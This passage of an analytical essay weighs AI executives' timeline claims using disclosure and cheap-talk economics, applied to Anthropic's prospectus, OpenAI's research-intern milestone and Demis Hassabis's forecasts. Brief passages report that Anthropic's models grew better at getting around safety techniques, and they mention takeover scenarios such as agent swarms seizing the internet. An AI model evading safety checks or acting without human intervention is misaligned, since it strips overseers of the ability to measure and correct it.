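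A large bet by Amodei on a country of geniuses by the end of 2028 would be more informative than Anthropic's compute deals, because customers and rivals wouldn't give him a reason to make it, though investors might. Each co-founder's holding was worth about $21 billion, on average, at the offer price. If a founder thought the chance was 25% and bet $1 billion at even odds that it would happen, he would expect to lose $500 million. He would make that back if the publicity raised Anthropic's share price by about 2.4%.

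## The view that only checkable statements deserve weight

A founder who bet a billion dollars on a date would show that he believed it, but he could still be wrong. The strictest listeners therefore give a timeline claim no weight until it comes with evidence about AI systems that outsiders can check, whatever the executive believes. Economists call sharing such evidence verifiable disclosure, because a company can withhold the evidence but can't fake it.

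"Our AI will soon do research by itself" is cheap talk. A claim that an AI has solved particular research problems is verifiable if other scientists can test the solutions. A forecast with a date and a clear test falls in between, because nobody can check it until that date.

### Why silence can be bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that a company may not be able to hide bad results by keeping quiet. Wu (2022) explains in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* that, under their result, a seller who wants a buyer to think highly of his product has to disclose everything, because the buyer will otherwise assume the worst.

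Suppose each AI company has measured the share of its research tasks that its AI can finish alone. Listeners think each company's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each company wants them to think its share is as high as possible. If every company kept quiet, listeners would guess 0.5 for each, so any company with a share above 0.5 would gain by publishing it. Once those companies publish, listeners infer that a silent company's share is below 0.5 and guess 0.25. Companies above 0.25 then publish, and the guess for silent companies falls to 0.125. This process, called unravelling, continues until listeners take silence to mean a share of 0.

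The listener ends up with all the evidence, although nobody forced the company to publish any. But this works only if she is sure that the evidence exists and that the company loses nothing by publishing it. She also has to interpret silence as harshly as the theory requires, which people in experiments often don't.

### Companies with nothing to show, or something to protect

Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a firm may be silent because it has no evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI company never measured the share. Companies that did measure it publish only if it is above some cutoff t. Half of all companies then have nothing to publish, and their average share is 1/2. Another t/2 of all companies are hiding a share below t, and theirs averages t/2. The average among silent companies is therefore:

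(1/2 × 1/2 + t/2 × t/2) / (1/2 + t/2)

A company at the cutoff must be indifferent between publishing t and being taken for an average silent company, so that average must equal t. This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, which gives t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Out of 100 companies, about 29 publish, 50 have nothing to publish and 21 are hiding something. The listener can't tell the last two groups apart, so silence lowers her guess only from 0.5 to 0.41.

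The more certain she is that the company has the evidence, the more she can learn from its silence:

| Chance the company has no evidence | Companies stay silent below | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 90% |

Robert Verrecchia argued in 1983 that companies may also stay silent because publishing can reveal secrets to competitors. Suppose the company is certain to have the evidence, but publishing it harms the company as much as a 0.1 drop in the listener's guess would. A company at the cutoff t gets t − 0.1 if it publishes and t/2 if it doesn't, so the cutoff is 0.2. If the harm is 0.5 or more, no company publishes.

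AI companies have many secrets of this kind. A detailed account of how Claude speeds up Anthropic's research might help OpenAI do the same. The company furthest ahead probably has the secrets most worth copying, so the company with the best evidence could lose the most by publishing it. An AI company's silence about an unreleased model might therefore hide good news, a possibility that Verrecchia's assumption of a fixed disclosure cost doesn't allow for.

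### Adding words to evidence

Evidence often proves less than the speaker wants to claim. In one of Wu's examples, a job applicant may be a financial analyst, an accountant or unskilled. Analysts and accountants have the same degree, which proves that they are skilled but not in which field. Whatever his skill, the applicant would rather work in finance. The firm loses twice as much by putting someone in the wrong job as it gains by putting him in the right one, so it won't hire him if he only shows the degree or only says which job he wants.

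The degree and the words can persuade the firm when used together. The analyst and the accountant both show their degrees. The analyst always asks for finance, while the accountant asks for finance half the time and accounting half the time. A request for finance then comes from the analyst two times in three, so the firm is willing to grant it half the time. It always grants a request for accounting. The accountant gets the same average payoff from either request, so he has no reason to change what he does.

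When an AI executive cites a verified test result and then says what it means for AI research, the result rules out the possibility that his models are useless. This may give his interpretation some weight, but a listener shouldn't treat the interpretation as if the test had verified it too.

She also has to ask which tests the company left out. Suppose a company runs ten tests, with scores equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and publishes only its best. On average, that score will be about 91%, even though the average across all ten is 50%. The published result is true and checkable, but it misleads a listener who doesn't know about the other nine.

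### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI set itself the goals of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while "people still set our research priorities".

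This is a better forecast than "AGI soon", since it names a month and a fairly specific ability. But OpenAI also judged whether it came true.

People still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that ran for four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). That doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, because its definition allows for human direction, and human interns need help too. But the word "automated" seems to somewhat overstate how independently the agents work.

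The figure also covers only successes. If the AI needed help with 55% of its successes, it would finish 36% of all the tasks alone at an 80% success rate, but only 18% at a 40% success rate.

An outsider can check that OpenAI made its announcement on time and compare it with the goal. She can't rerun the internal tasks or see what OpenAI counted as a success. She can give released models research problems of her own, as Kirgis and colleagues did in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using questions from two unpublished papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results. Two cases aren't many, and the questions were open-ended, whereas OpenAI's intern only has to handle well-defined tasks. OpenAI may therefore be right about its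 intern and still be far from building an automated researcher.

To see how much the choice of judge matters, suppose a listener thought OpenAI had a 50% chance of reaching its first goal on time. She thinks the company would be 95% likely to announce success if it had succeeded and 50% likely if it had fallen just short. The announcement then raises her belief that it succeeded to about 66%. If an outside evaluator had chosen the tasks and had only a 10% chance of passing a system that fell short, a pass would have raised her belief to about 90%.

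OpenAI still has time to agree in advance with an outsider on the tasks and pass mark for its March 2028 goal. If it doesn't, it will again judge for itself whether it succeeded, and "automated AI researcher" is harder to define than "intern".

### Claude's 26%

Anthropic publishes a measurement it can update, called the R&D Automation Index. In September 2026, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work Claude leads.

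Anthropic also disclosed that its own models made the ratings. A model could share the blind spots of the models it rates, though that doesn't mean the 26% is too high. If a newer Claude made the later ratings and gave higher ratings to the same work, some of the increase would come from the change of rater. An outsider would want to see people rate a random sample of the same work, and one model rate the work from both months.

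Even if the 26% figure were accurate, an observer couldn't tell from it how much faster research is going. If the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% as long, so it would be only about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also made people 1.5 times as fast at the other 74%, research would be about twice as fast.

That happens to match METR's estimate that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier pace, although METR was measuring something else. In June, however, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. If METR's central estimate is right, someone who used code output to measure progress would overestimate the acceleration by a factor of about four.

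METR has less reason to flatter Claude than Anthropic does. But METR said in May 2026 that its measure of task length was unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks, and the best models had already reached about that level. Outsiders therefore can't rely on it to judge whether AI can do work that takes a researcher several days, which is what they now most want to know. METR got around this problem in its study of Anthropic by looking inside the company, which it could do only because Anthropic let it in.

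### Letting evaluators in

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators within the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could make silence more informative. An outsider usually doesn't know whether a company has measured how much its unreleased models speed up research. If evaluators can see every measurement, or make their own, she knows that the evidence exists. In Dye's model, lowering the chance that a company has no evidence from 50% to 10% lowers the cutoff above which it publishes from 0.41 to 0.24. If the evaluators can publish without the company's approval, the company can't hide results below the cutoff either.

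They would also solve the problem of selected tests, provided the company agreed to publication before anyone knew the results. An evaluator who sees everything but needs permission to publish may only give the company a more credible way to announce good news. It also matters who pays the evaluators and whether the company can replace them.

As far as outsiders can tell, these are still promises. Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's S-1 to mean that the company will host the evaluators but will take the essay's other steps to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Outsiders should count the pledges as kept only once Anthropic and OpenAI name the evaluators and say what those evaluators can see and publish. Until then, the pledges are cheap talk about future disclosure, although breaking such specific public promises would embarrass the companies.

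Evaluators could verify that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research, but they would still have to extrapolate from that figure to a date, as the executives do. Two evaluators with the same access could easily disagree about 2028.

### What Anthropic told investors

Amodei faces little legal risk for what he writes in an essay. The S-1 carries more, because people who buy shares in an offering can sue over a false statement of an important fact in the registration statement without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. US law normally shields listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but Congress excluded initial offerings from this safe harbour because a newly listed company has no record of public reporting that investors can use to judge its forecasts.

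The S-1 is much closer to Kartik's model of costly lying than to cheap talk. But the law penalizes some kinds of error more than others, which affects how a reader should interpret the filing.

Statements of present fact are the most reliable kind in the filing, because a false one could cost the company money. According to the filing, as reported in Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase. In June, the company had reported over 80% for May. If it measured both figures the same way, Amodei's forecast of 90% seems to have come true at Anthropic about a year after its September 2025 deadline.

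The company also made statements about self-improving AI that investors could hold against it. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company said in an updated filing that none of its current models had been found to exceed its internal threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", although it was still evaluating the data. It admitted it hadn't always noticed past accelerations immediately. It also said it didn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight.

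Amodei went further in his September essay, writing that recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) "is starting to happen across the industry". Both statements can be true, since the process can start without crossing the company's threshold. But a listener who wants to know how far it had progressed should give more weight to the filing, which is more specific and riskier to get wrong.

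### Warnings are cheap in a prospectus

Anthropic also said in the updated filing that it may soon reach its threshold. This is a warning rather than a timeline claim with legal force, and lawyers have a strong reason to include warnings. Shareholders can sue if a company leaves out a risk that later materialises, while including one that never does loses the company little. Courts may also excuse a wrong forecast if specific warnings accompanied it.

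Suppose leaving out a warning would cost Anthropic $10 billion if the event happened, and including it would cost $10 million by putting off some investors. Anthropic should then warn of anything with more than a 0.1% chance. An investor who reads that something "may" happen could infer only that the company thinks it is at least that likely. The word "soon" adds a little information, because lawyers could have left it out and still covered the risk.

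This is probably why Anthropic's list of risks is so long. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. But SpaceX's much shorter list had to satisfy the same law, so legal caution may not explain all 93 pages.

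Some of the warnings are more informative because they describe things that have already happened. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic says its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research", and have become better at getting around some safety techniques. Anthropic adds that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) "may decline as a result". No lawyer would invent the first two claims to protect the company, and they are evidence that Claude contributes to its own development.

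Anthropic also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the filing, and says this concern exists even within the company. Mowshowitz thinks the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Nolan cites Amodei's own estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, which is much more alarming than saying that AI "could" pose such a risk.

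### The missing dates

Amodei's essay and the prospectus differ most on timing. In September, he warned that within six to twelve months, AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. The risk-factor passages quoted by Boston 25 News, Nolan and CBS News describe AI acting harmfully "at scale without human intervention" and progress outpacing the company's ability to evaluate new models, but they don't give a year for either.

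Amodei left out his dates when he could be sued over them, but that is only weak evidence that he doesn't believe them. A company has no general duty to publish forecasts, and one that promised powerful AI by 2028 would give its shareholders grounds to sue if the technology hadn't arrived by 2029. Its lawyers would almost certainly want the date removed whether or not Amodei was sure of it. If they would get it removed 95% of the time when he believed it and 99% of the time when he didn't, a listener who started out 50% confident that he believed it would drop only to 49% after seeing it left out.

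Other omissions are harder to excuse. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* notes that Anthropic's September draft prospectus didn't disclose how much the company had spent on safety research. Anthropic almost certainly knew its own budget, so Dye's innocent explanation for silence mostly doesn't apply, though Verrecchia's might. The company did report in a blog post that safety received 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July. A sceptic might conclude that total safety spending was unimpressive too.

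A timeline also depends on how fast a company chooses to go. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay as saying that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". On the day the shares began trading, he promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Anthropic had told investors in its September draft that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. These statements are compatible, because a company could release models often and still delay a dangerous one. Still, if the essay led an observer to expect Anthropic to slow down, they should expect it a little less after reading the draft.

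OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. It filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026 (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). In September, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and said the listing had moved to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). If OpenAI keeps to that schedule, it will have to publish a prospectus before its automated researcher is due in March 2028. Its lawyers will probably want to leave out that date or surround it with warnings. A firm promise in the prospectus to meet it would therefore be surprising, and much better evidence of confidence than the original announcement.

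## Which way an executive's interests point

A listener can't correct an executive's date for bias until she knows whether he wants people to expect AGI sooner or later than he does. The sceptics assume he wants them to expect it sooner, because that is what investors pay for. But he has other audiences too, and some of them may react to "soon" in ways he doesn't like.

| Who hears "soon" | What they might do | Does he want that? |
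|---|---|---|
| Investors | pay more for the company's shares | yes, especially just before it sells some |
| Recruits | join while the important work remains to be done, or stay away because it frightens them | only if they join |
| Customers | sign up early, or wait for a better model | only if they sign up |
| Regulators | restrict the company, or help it beat foreign competitors | depends on the rules |
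| Rivals | spend more to catch up, or give up | only if they give up |

An executive's overall bias depends on how much he cares about each audience. Suppose he wants investors to expect AGI two years too early and regulators to expect it a year too late, and investors matter three times as much to him. If his losses grow with the square of the gap between the date each audience expects and the date he wants it to expect, the date he would most like everyone to expect is the weighted average, (3 × 2 − 1)/4 years, or 15 months too early. If he welcomes regulation, he may want regulators to expect AGI two years too early as well, which would make his bias 24 months. A listener who misjudges only his attitude to regulation will get the correction wrong by nine months.

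### One statement, two audiences

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) asked whether a speaker who would lie to each of two audiences in private might tell both the truth in public. In their model, one of two statements is true, each audience chooses between two actions, and the speaker's payoff is the sum of what he gets from each audience.

Suppose AGI is either near or far off, and an executive speaks to investors and regulators. If investors believe AGI is near, they give him money. This is worth 6 to him if AGI is near, but only 3 if it is far off, because he will later have to face them when it hasn't arrived. If regulators believe AGI is near, they impose rules that lower his payoff by 4 in either case. If an audience believes AGI is far off, his payoff from that audience is 0.

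| | Investors believe "soon" | Regulators believe "soon" | Both believe "soon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | +6 | −4 | +2 |
| AGI is far off | +3 | −4 | −1 |

In private, the executive would tell investors "soon" and regulators "not soon" whatever the facts were, so neither should rely on what he says. When he speaks publicly to both, saying "soon" benefits him only if it is true, so both can believe him.

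Let v be what the executive gains by telling investors the truth instead of a lie, and w the same for regulators. In this example, v is 6 if AGI is near and −3 if it is far off, while w is −4 and 4 in the same two cases. He can be credible to investors in private only if v isn't negative in either case. In public, only the sum v + w has to meet this condition, and here it is 2 if AGI is near and 1 if it is far off. So if he would be honest with each audience in private, he would also be honest in public, but the reverse isn't always true.

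The example works only because the cost of regulation is more than he gains from investors when AGI is far off and less than he gains when it is near. If investors' money were worth 6 to him even when AGI was far off, he would gain 2 by saying "soon" in either case. His public statements would then be uninformative too, even though the two audiences would still give him opposing incentives.

The threat of regulation also has to be credible to deter him. If there were only a 50% chance that regulators would act on "soon", the expected cost of saying it would fall from 4 to 2, and he would always say it. In September 2026, Donald Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" (The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*), so American executives had little reason to worry that talk of imminent AGI would bring federal rules. They may have more reason to worry from January, when the Democrats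 take over Congress.

Adding a second audience can also make a speaker less credible to the first. Farrell and Gibbons describe a company that could speak credibly to the capital market alone but would always try to discourage a potential competitor. If it cares more about the capital market's response than the competitor's, its public statements are credible and inform both, but if it cares more about the competitor's, the capital market can't believe them. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, considered three possible facts instead of two and found cases where private statements could convey information but no public statement was credible.

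An executive may also prefer to be vague. Suppose investors will buy if they see at least a 20% chance that AGI is near, regulators will act only at 60%, and both now put the chance at 30%. If he says nothing informative, their estimates stay at 30% and he gets investment without regulation. Say that outcome is worth 6 to him if AGI is near and 3 if it is far off, while revealing the truth would be worth 2 if it is near and 0 if it is far off. This may be one reason for phrases like "could emerge as soon as", which are exciting enough to attract investors but too vague to prompt regulation.

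An executive's forecast deserves some credit when it is stated clearly to both audiences at once. In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok in October, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told economists, bankers and policymakers that the world was in the early stages of the singularity and that they should expect rapid change. Because he was addressing them together, he couldn't give each group a different date. By contrast, *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises a book by the journalist Kevin Roose in which former colleagues complain that Sam Altman tells different people different things. If they are right, his public statements are better evidence of what he thinks than his private ones.

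### Warnings and calls to slow down

The executive in the two-by-two example dislikes regulation, but Amodei asked for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted evaluators inside every leading company. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, with an exemption from antitrust law, and the United States to seek coordination with China. The company he led was about to sell shares, so at first sight he was arguing against his own interests.

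Critics think AI executives serve their own interests when they warn about AI's dangers. Some see the warnings as advertising, because an AI capable of destroying humanity would also be capable of routine work such as a company's accounts. Others see them as a distraction. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* argues that talk of a hypothetical superintelligence makes it easier to overlook the harm AI is already doing. Vice President Vance called the companies' requests for regulation "a bit of a Trojan horse".

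The charge of advertising got some support on 30 November, when Amodei published a second part of the essay. He said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Anthropic's shares rose 5% that day, according to *Anthropic* (2026) in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. He also said that Claude had helped Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, according to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) on the Japanese news site マイナビニュース. So an essay about safety can also promote the company's product. But one day's prices can't show that the warnings caused the rise, especially since the shares had been trading for only about a week and had been volatile throughout.

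The most common charge is that big AI companies want rules that shut out smaller ones. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with Amodei's proposals.

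The details of what Anthropic has asked for make this less convincing. The rules it proposed in June would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. They wouldn't apply to a start-up with ten employees. They would apply to one trying to catch up with Anthropic, but by then it would be spending a billion dollars a year and could probably afford to comply.

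In his November essay, Amodei also proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model before using it to improve the next one. The wait would hurt a company more if its AI did more of its research, and Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its own research. But the wait would also slow OpenAI down, and a company that is ahead may be happy for everyone to slow down together.

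The executives' reactions to the September essay only partly fit the capture story. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that Altman supported pacing, while Mark Zuckerberg, whose company is further behind, opposed an industry-wide slowdown. We would expect this if a slowdown protected the leaders. But Elon Musk, who is also behind, supported pacing too. His company does sell Anthropic a lot of computing power, so he isn't just a rival.

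Other critics think the companies want weak rules to avoid strong ones. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, warned that a federal law requiring only basic disclosure might stop states from demanding more. Gabriela Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, suspects that the September proposals were an attempt to act before the government did. Amodei's second part addresses some of these concerns. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants compliance to be mandatory, states to remain free to set stricter rules, and companies to stay liable for the harm they cause.

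### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander calls all the stories about hype, distraction and capture "clearly false". He first points out that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio turned to activism the same year. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried.

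Alexander's other main argument is that the executives were worried about AI before they had companies. In October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long recorded conversation about the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped AI developers could cooperate instead of racing. He can't have invented this concern to help Anthropic sell shares in 2026.

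This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the executives made up the danger, but a weaker one to Sacks, who called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about" and accused Anthropic of exaggerating them. Amodei could have been sincerely worried in 2013 and still be exaggerating now.

Alexander's evidence is also about danger rather than dates. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% whether she expects AGI in 2028 or 2060, and someone who discussed superintelligence in 2013 didn't necessarily expect it soon. So even if Alexander is right about Amodei's motives, a listener still wouldn't know whether to believe "within six to twelve months".

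In fact, sincere concern can bias a date. Suppose an executive thinks good rules take years to pass and wants governments to start now, even if AGI is far off. He then has a reason to say "soon" in either case. The two-by-two example shows how much depends on why he wants regulation. The investors' part stays the same, and only what he gets from the regulators changes:

| His attitude to regulation | Total from "soon" if AGI is near | Total from "soon" if AGI is far off | What he says in public |
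|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only hurt the company | 6 − 4 = 2 | 3 − 4 = −1 | the truth |
| Rules keep out competitors | 6 + 4 = 10 | 3 + 4 = 7 | always "soon" |
| He wants rules only if AGI is near | 6 + 4 = 10 | 3 − 4 = −1 | the truth |
| He wants rules early, just in case | 6 + 4 = 10 | 3 + 2 = 5 | always "soon" |

A greedy executive who wants to keep out competitors and a public-spirited one who wants governments to prepare both say that powerful AI is coming soon. A listener who only wants to know the date should discount both.

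There is some evidence of the public-spirited kind of slant. Demis Hassabis ended Google's developer conference in May by saying that humanity was at the "foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that his team had debated the line "back and forth" and that he wanted to be authentic (*DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*). He has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026).

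Others accuse Hassabis of the opposite. In July, he proposed an American standards body for the most advanced models. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, the blogger thezvi praised how strongly Hassabis described AI's importance but complained that he avoided naming the worst risks, which thezvi thought was "clearly" strategic. Someone who wants moderate regulation may want people to be alarmed about how soon advanced AI will arrive but not about its dangers. A listener therefore shouldn't assume that someone who plays down either the timeline or the danger is playing down both.

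### Founders who already believed

Even an honest executive may give dates that are too early, because AI companies attract people who already expect AGI soon. Hassabis, for example, says he has spent his "whole life working on AGI".

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 equally well-informed people estimate when AGI will arrive. Their estimates form a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years and an average of the start of 2040, which turns out to be right. If the 100 who expect AGI earliest go to work at AI companies, their average estimate is early 2031, nearly nine years too early. If the earliest 500 go instead, their average is about four years too early. This bias arises without anyone lying, and each employee can truthfully say that all their colleagues agree.

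As Alexander points out, Amodei was worried about superintelligence in 2013, before he had a company. This suggests that Amodei is sincere, but it also suggests that his beliefs led him to the job. The same is probably true of many who resigned and gave up shares to warn about AI, so their agreement with their former bosses doesn't independently confirm the bosses' timelines.

Selection doesn't always make people wrong. VandeHei says that Altman and Amodei built their companies on the idea that AI would keep improving as companies made it bigger, while Hassabis was deeply sceptical and fell behind. Altman and Amodei were right about that. If people at AI companies expect AGI early partly because they understand the technology better, a listener who corrects for the whole nine years will get too late a date. To know how much to correct, she would need to know what they believed before they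 joined and how accurate those beliefs proved.

### Hassabis's three dates in 2026

A listener can avoid some of these problems by comparing an executive's statements with his earlier ones. If Hassabis always gives a date two years earlier than he expects, the two years cancel out when the listener subtracts one date from another. Sincere over-optimism also cancels out if it stays constant.

Hassabis's AGI timeline shortened considerably in 2026. At Davos in January, he said that AGI was "5 to 10 years away". Around the start of June, he told an audience at Stanford "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, compared the two quotations and agreed with the January one. In October, Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that AGI would take two to three years, adding, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

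| When he spoke | What he said | Middle of his range | If he always subtracts two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5 to 10 years | mid-2033 | mid-2035 |
| Around the start of June | 2030, give or take a year | mid-2030 | mid-2032 |
| October | 2 to 3 years | spring 2029 | spring 2031 |

With or without the slant, his estimate moved three years earlier between January and June, and a bit over a year earlier by October. Someone who always said "five to ten years" would have given slightly later dates as the year went on, so his changes don't fit the habit that sceptics suspect in Musk.

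However, Hassabis also said at Davos that there was a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. If the decade ends with 2030, his median estimate had moved only about six months earlier by June. If it ends with 2029, his estimate had moved slightly later. The size of the shift therefore depends mostly on which January statement a listener starts from, and someone who wants a dramatic story will start from "5 to 10 years" because it makes the shift look larger.

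Press reports add to the confusion. According to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), the magazine gave Hassabis's earlier estimate as three to five years, while other outlets gave longer ones. These could all be accurate. Three to five years from May 2026 is 2029 to 2031, the same as "2030 plus or minus a year".

His definition seems to have stayed fairly stable between January and October, which matters because the comparison would be useless if he had loosened it. At Davos in January, it included the creativity to come up with a new theory of physics, and in October he still required the full range of human cognition. He also has a test in which an AI trained only on early twentieth-century knowledge has to work out Einstein's theories for itself.

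His interests changed more than his definition did. By May, he was trying to make governments pay attention, and in July, he asked for a standards body, a request that sounds more urgent if AGI is close. If his slant grew from nothing in January to two years in June, his actual estimate moved by one year, not three. Ramos reports that in August he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to work on AGI and its governance. That presumably gave him less reason to promote Google's products and more reason to promote regulation, but a listener can't easily tell which effect was bigger.

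Overreaction to news doesn't cancel out either. Hassabis told Axios in May (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that his forecast reflected growing confidence in the industry's technical approach, and he told Semafor that agents and coding tools were starting to work. If someone who has waited all his life for AGI reacts twice as strongly to such news as he should, a three-year shift in his forecast should have been a year and a half.

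Outsiders could see much of this progress. Cotra, who had no AI company to promote, also decided in early 2026 that she had underestimated AI. A listener therefore learns something new from Hassabis's shift only if it is larger than public evidence already justified.

### What would show the direction of the bias

The best evidence would be dates that executives gave when they didn't expect outsiders to hear them. If a lawsuit revealed that a company predicting 2028 in public had budgeted for 2032 in its internal plans, the gap would show that the public date was slanted and by roughly how much. If the internal date was also 2028, any problem with the forecast would be sincere over-optimism.

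An observer can also check whether an executive's forecasts change when his interests change but the pace of technical progress doesn't. Amodei needed investors badly in November 2026 and will need them less in the months after the offering. If in 2027 he starts giving later dates while Anthropic's models keep improving as fast as he expected, his need for investors was probably part of the reason for the early ones. Hassabis gave earlier dates after he gave up running DeepMind, which counts a little against the idea that he was mainly selling Google's products.

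Anthropic's positions on bills in Congress may show what it wants from regulators. If it supports a bill that puts heavier costs on it than on its smaller rivals, regulatory capture will look like a much less plausible motive. Capture will look more plausible if the company supports only bills that also override stricter state laws, despite what Amodei wrote in November.

Measuring selection would require asking AI researchers for their timelines before they decide whether to accept a job at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If those who accept already give earlier dates than those who decline, the gap is selection. If their dates become earlier only after they join, they may have learned something inside the company or started to believe its sales pitch.

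## What studies of analysts, managers and laboratory subjects found

A listener may know which way an executive's interests would bias his forecasts, but she also needs to know how much people in his position usually bias theirs, and whether listeners usually correct for it enough. Few AI timeline claims can be checked yet, so most of the evidence comes from studies of other forecasts. Stock analysts and company managers make thousands of forecasts in which they have a stake, and economists have put volunteers in the same position in laboratory experiments.

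### Analysts who rarely say "sell"

Brokerage analysts advise investors to buy, hold or sell particular shares, and they have several reasons to be positive. Anyone can act on advice to buy, but advice to sell is mostly useful to people who already own the shares, so buy recommendations earn the brokerage more commission. Companies also tend to cut off contact with analysts who rate them badly. The pressure is greatest on affiliated analysts, whose employer also earns fees by helping the company sell its shares or bonds.

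Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, examined 121,130 recommendations made between October 1993 and December 2002 on companies listed in New York. Fewer than 5% were "sell" or "strong sell". On a scale from 1 for "strong sell" to 5 for "strong buy", unaffiliated analysts averaged 3.76 and affiliated ones about a quarter of a point more. Affiliated analysts also left their positive recommendations in place about 70 days longer. Portfolios based on a literal reading of the advice did worse than the market, and those based on affiliated analysts' advice did worst.

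To find out who was following the advice, Malmendier and Shanthikumar treated trades under $20,000 as coming from individuals and trades over $50,000 as coming from institutions such as pension funds. They worked out from the price whether the buyer or the seller had been in more of a hurry to trade. If buyers were unusually eager after a recommendation, they counted this as buying pressure. The published version, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, reports this pattern:

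| Analyst's advice | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | buy | buy |
| Buy | no reaction | buy |
| Hold | sell | no reaction |

Large traders treated most recommendations as one level lower than stated, and discounted them further if the analyst was affiliated. Small traders followed the recommendations as stated. The blog Overcoming Bias turned this into advice for small investors to treat "buy" as "hold" and "hold" as "sell", and to go one level lower still if the analyst is affiliated.

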